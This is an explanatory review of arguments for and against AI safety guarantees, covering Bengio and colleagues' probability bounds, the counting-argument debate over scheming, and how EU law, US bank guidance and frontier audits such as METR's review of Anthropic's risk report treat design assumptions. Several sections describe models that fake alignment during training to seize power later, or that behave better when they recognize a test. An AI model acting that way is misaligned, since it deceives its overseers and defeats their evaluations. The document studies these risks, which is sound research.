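Bengio and colleagues state that neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. For R_shell, a reviewer could draw random predictors from a loss band and count the dangerous ones. To show with 95% confidence that the dangerous fraction is below 10⁻⁹, the reviewer would need about 3 billion independent draws from each band, none of them dangerous.

Low-loss bands are the hardest to sample because random weights almost never produce a competent network. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics, but the one Pakman and colleagues used could take weeks even for small networks.

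Another approach starts with a trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a method for estimating how likely random initialization is to produce a network that behaves almost the same way, and applies it to Pythia 31M, a small language model. A reviewer could compare such estimates for a safe network and a dangerous one, but R_shell depends on all the dangerous networks in a band, including kinds nobody has found. The reviewer would also need to decide which networks are dangerous, and the definition of "dangerous" relies on a posterior that nobody can calculate exactly.

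C_bad is no easier to measure. To confirm a limit of 10⁻⁶ by repeated training, developers would need about 3 million complete runs without a dangerous result. A test that uses less compute would compare predictors with equal loss and check whether anything that influences training, such as gradient size, also predicts which of them are dangerous. A strong association would be a warning that training could favor the dangerous ones, but a weak one would be less informative because the dangerous predictors used in the test might not resemble those that training would actually produce.

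Reviewers are more likely to refute the claim that R_shell is small than to confirm it. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors and treating many discoveries as evidence against the claim. Reviewers have to account for the search method when interpreting these discoveries, because an intensive search can find networks that random sampling would almost never produce. Finding no dangerous predictors does not confirm the claim, since reviewers may only have searched in the wrong place.

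### Hidden knowledge and approximate inference

One objection is that a predictor might represent a danger internally and still report that an action is safe. Getting a model to reveal such information is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio and colleagues reply that their system can state its reasons. The Explainer proposes statements, the predictor gives each a probability, and these probabilities determine the final answer. A false rationale should therefore create inconsistencies that training penalizes.

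They concede that some knowledge may have no verbal form. They argue that a hidden process using such knowledge to cause harm would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound covers. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that R_shell and C_bad are small. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the aim more simply, as a system that might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

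The other objection is that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a system of this size. Bengio and colleagues answer that more computation should reduce the errors, that averaging over several explanations can help, and that the system can withhold answers when it is uncertain. They add that approximation errors do not by themselves reward a predictor for steering the world. This last point is convincing, but a safety margin has to be larger than the error, which is hard to measure without knowing the right answer.

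Rare errors could also matter more than their frequency suggests. The paper's accuracy result allows a predictor to be confidently wrong on some unusual questions. If that happened once in a million questions, a program that checked 10 million possible plans would encounter about ten such errors. A program that searched for plans the guardrail would accept might select exactly the plans the predictor got wrong. The theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor, or questions designed to mislead it.

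This limit matters because many customers want agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that this was the main practical objection until recently. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. They think it might arrive too late, because frontier systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

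### Counting arguments about scheming

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor because there are few ways to be dangerous. Other researchers have used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion about conventional AI systems. They worry about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later.

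Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the counting argument for expecting schemers. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since pretending to be helpful would serve them all. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training might be expected to select one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which holds only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight. He still thinks much of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting argument.

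Evan Hubinger has made a related argument from simplicity, which he measures by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. A schemer's goal can be very simple and may take less code than the goal its developers intended. Carlsmith warns that people are often vague about what they mean by simplicity and how training is supposed to favor it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both arguments. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Almost all of them fail on new problems, but the network learned to generalize, so counting functions was a very poor way to predict what training would produce.

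Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If "scheming" and "not scheming" are the only two, each gets 50%, but if every possible goal is a separate case, schemers get nearly all of the probability.

They also doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal that training could fill with any goal. In their view, an AI system's goals are descriptions of patterns in its behavior. They argue that known inductive biases make scheming less likely. For example, they say networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer would have to react sharply to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

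### Which measure to count with

Defenders replied that one should count programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. A table of the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits. In a 20,000-bit program, that leaves 5,800 bits free to take any value. A rule for addition might need only 1,000 bits, leaving 19,000 free. About 2^13,200 times as many programs would then contain the rule as the table, so counting programs correctly favors generalization. The experiments on random networks give some support to the idea that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights.

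In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, and that the goal its developers intended takes 30 bits. A schemer takes 20 bits for the strategy of pretending and 15 bits for its own goal, so each particular schemer is 32 times less likely than the intended model. But there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible goals of that length, so schemers as a group are 1,024 times more likely.

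If the strategy takes 40 bits instead of 20, the intended model is 1,024 times more likely than all the schemers together. The number of possible goals doesn't affect this, because every extra bit doubles the number of goals and halves the probability of each. The intended model is more likely only if the strategy takes more bits than the intended goal, and nobody has measured either in a real network.

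Byrnes accepts that deception needs more planning than honesty, which counts against deception in an untrained network, but replies that a powerful AI system would already be able to plan, so a schemer would not need to develop that ability separately. This reply is good if one assumes such a system, but it does not show that training would direct the ability towards a hidden goal. Byrnes also agrees that the counting argument would provide negligible evidence if scheming were ruled out for other reasons.

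Another defender in the discussion concedes that every counting argument needs "some kind of measure", but expects all reasonable measures to favor goals that people would not want. A critic answers with an experiment in which a game-playing system learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games corrected this. Many strange rules must also have fitted the new games, but the system did not learn one. The result shows that a little suitable data can overcome a bad bias in a simple game where the developers could see the mistake, but a successful schemer would hide the mistake from them.

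The dispute has continued, for example in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post. Both sides still rely on a prior over trained models that nobody has verified. Those who expect scheming assume that the prior gives substantial weight to models with hidden goals. Belrose and Pope have better evidence that networks generalize on ordinary tasks, but to reach a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%, they must assume that the bias that helps networks generalize also works against scheming.

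Bengio and colleagues are more explicit about this than most participants, naming the initialization distribution and allowing separately for the effect of training. But they estimate R_shell by counting patterns of error, and the addition example shows that such counts can be badly misleading. Of the functions that fitted all 992 examples, the fraction that could really add was far below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The network still learned to generalize, although the training examples gave no direct signal about the other problems. Either random initialization already made that kind of function more likely, or training did. A behavior that looks extremely rare by count can therefore have a large R_shell or a large C_bad in the bound, and a developer would need to rule out both for harmful behavior.

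## What laws and auditors now ask about design assumptions

Bengio and colleagues name the two priors that their safety argument depends on. The European Union's AI Act and US guidance for banks both call for a description of the assumptions behind a design, but neither requires other developers to name their systems' priors. A developer can often describe those assumptions without knowing what prior the system has.

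### Documenting, testing and validating

Suppose a lender has always refused applicants who have no credit history, so its repayment records cover only people who have one. The lender trains a network on these records and plans to use it for all applicants. The network's predictions for applicants without a credit history will depend heavily on its prior, because the records contain nobody like them.

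The lender can document an assumption by writing that people without a credit history repay as often as others with similar incomes and debts. It can test the network by entering invented applicants and looking at the predictions. The predictions for applicants without a history might be quite different from what the written assumption implies.

Neither step shows whether the assumption is true. To validate it, the lender needs outside evidence, perhaps from lending to 200 such applicants chosen at random and absorbing the losses from any defaults. If the network predicts that 10% will default, there should be about 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 4. If there are 36, the assumption is almost certainly wrong.

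### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in lending, hiring, policing and medical devices. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission publishes the current text article by article.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to have data procedures that cover their design choices and "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data measure. The lender, for instance, might have to justify treating a missed payment as a sign of financial trouble. It would also have to identify gaps in the data, such as the missing applicants, and show that the data suit the people and places the system will cover.

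Article 10 requires suitable data but sets no such requirement for the learner. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained all used the same data, so they would all get the same result under Article 10, although they behaved differently on pixelated pictures. The article also requires checks for "biases", but only for those that could endanger health, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

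Annex IV comes closer to requiring developers to describe a prior. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must include the main design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimizes for, and signed and dated test reports. Under Article 11, developers must prepare this documentation before the system goes on the market, in enough detail for authorities to assess whether the system complies. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

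The lender might write that it chose a transformer because that design was the most accurate in its tests, and that it assumed future applicants would resemble past ones. That would give a rationale and an assumption, but an official reading it would not learn how the network treats an applicant unlike any in the records.

Annex XI repeats the phrase about rationale and assumptions for general-purpose models and applies it to the training process as well. It also requires developers to describe how they obtained and filtered the data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a very large scale, must add a detailed account of their evaluations and, where applicable, of adversarial testing.

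Few people will see these documents. Under Article 53, developers provide them on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Companies that build on a model receive separate documentation about its capabilities and limitations, so a lender using a general-purpose model might never learn the model's stated assumptions. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open-source license are exempt from both sets of documents, unless the model has systemic risk. Outsiders can test these open models freely but may have no written rationale to compare with the results.

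Only the duties for general-purpose models apply in December 2026. Before this summer's amendments, the European Commission described these duties as already applicable, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendments did not roll back anything in force. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the lender's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Many of the technical standards that would explain how to comply are still unfinished.

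### Conceptual soundness in US banking

US bank regulators have asked about modeling assumptions since at least 2011. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes how a bank should check a model, generally before first using it.

As part of the check, reviewers assess a model's "conceptual soundness" by examining the main modeling choices, the assumptions, the developers' judgments and the data they selected. Another part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Developers may also test a model on data from a later period than the training data, or see how the results change under other assumptions. The guidance recommends "effective challenge" by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get a model changed.

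This regime resembles the FDA's review of a prior more closely than the other AI regimes considered here do. A reviewer at the lender could ask why anyone should expect people without a credit history to resemble people who have one, and could delay the launch until someone answered.

The revised guidance suggests alternatives for some models where a theoretical review is impractical, such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. Comparisons can miss errors that the models share, as with Rocha and colleagues' ordinary networks, but the guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on common assumptions.

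The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank will not face criticism merely for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would cover the lender's credit network but not a language model that read the applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announces a plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

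### What auditors of frontier models can examine

No comparable guidance exists for the most capable models, and outside scrutiny of them depends largely on what each developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

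Auditors might see a model's internals and training records and interview staff, so they could check whether the developer had described the model's training truthfully. But the levels measure confidence in an audit's findings. Even a perfect audit of the training records might not reveal what the model had learned to assume, as with Vafa and colleagues' planetary model.

Current audits are much more limited. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, the nonprofit evaluator METR had API access to it for ten business days. METR mainly tested whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment (METR, 2026).

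### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company's safety argument can contain claims about a prior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company. It supports this rating with four claims, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment.

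The claim about training comes closest to stating a prior, because it concerns what a particular process tends to produce. Anthropic calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the process produced such misalignment.

Anthropic's use of earlier models as evidence is like borrowing adult data for a children's trial. Suppose ten earlier models had no such misalignment, and the new one is comparable. Even if 26% of such models were misaligned, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in ten, so an auditor cannot conclude from this record alone that the problem is very rare. The new model also may not be comparable, since Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

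Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they behave better when they recognize a test, the assessment of the new models and the good record of the earlier ones could both be misleading.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring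 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

METR later had much more access when it studied a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. With this access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An auditor of priors would need many details of training, which would often raise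 the same concern.

Auditors' access may improve, because in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators who would work inside the company and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection matters more for a review of training records than for behavioral tests, because other researchers can repeat a test on a released model but cannot check a judgment that rests on confidential files.

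### How the demands compare

| Regime | Documentation | Behavioral tests | Validation of the prior | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Design choices, rationale and assumptions | Accuracy, robustness and discriminatory effects | Only of the data, which must suit the intended use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The same, for authorities on request | Evaluation results, with more detail for systemic risk | None | In force |
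| US bank guidance | Modeling choices, assumptions and judgments | Comparison with real outcomes | Review of assumptions, or a more practical substitute | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents |
| AI Assurance Levels | Access to training records and model internals | Tests of systems, plus a review of company practices | Possible with enough access, but not a separate requirement | Proposal |
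| METR's October review | Anthropic's written argument | None by METR | A judgment of Anthropic's reasoning | Voluntary |

### Whether to ask for more

METR's October review gives one reason for stronger duties. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, and they will need other evidence. Behavioral tests may not provide enough, because a model can pass them and still misbehave in situations far from its training, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

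Regulators could already ask for some evidence about priors. Developers could report how much networks trained from different random seeds disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and which datasets guided their design choices. They could also disclose any documents they used just before fine-tuning, since these can change what a model learns from it. The EU might not need a new law to require this, because the Commission can amend both annexes in response to technical progress.

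Training a small credit network ten more times might take an afternoon, but training a frontier model ten more times could cost nearly ten times as much as the original run.

There is also a good case for spending the effort on behavioral tests instead. Nobody can yet state the prior of a large language model, so a duty to validate it might mostly produce paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". A behavioral test measures the combined effect of architecture, data and training, and can reveal faults that no one could have predicted from any one of these. Testing also avoids wasting effort on bad assumptions that the data have since corrected.

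Testing is practical for fairly common faults. If a system completes 30,000 independent tests without a harmful response, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but only for uses like those tested. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on whether testers can safely recreate the situations that matter. The lender can try out its assumption with 200 loans, but nobody can safely give an AI agent control of a power grid to see whether it behaves differently when its actions have real consequences.

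Regulators could combine the approaches by having an auditor choose unfamiliar cases and requiring the developer to predict, from its documented assumptions, what the system will do before anyone tests it. Frequent mistakes would show that the documents leave out something important. This is a kind of prior predictive check that does not require anyone to write down the prior, and a developer could not pass it with general statements about design. Many developers might do badly at first, since the safety experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment experiment failed to predict its result.
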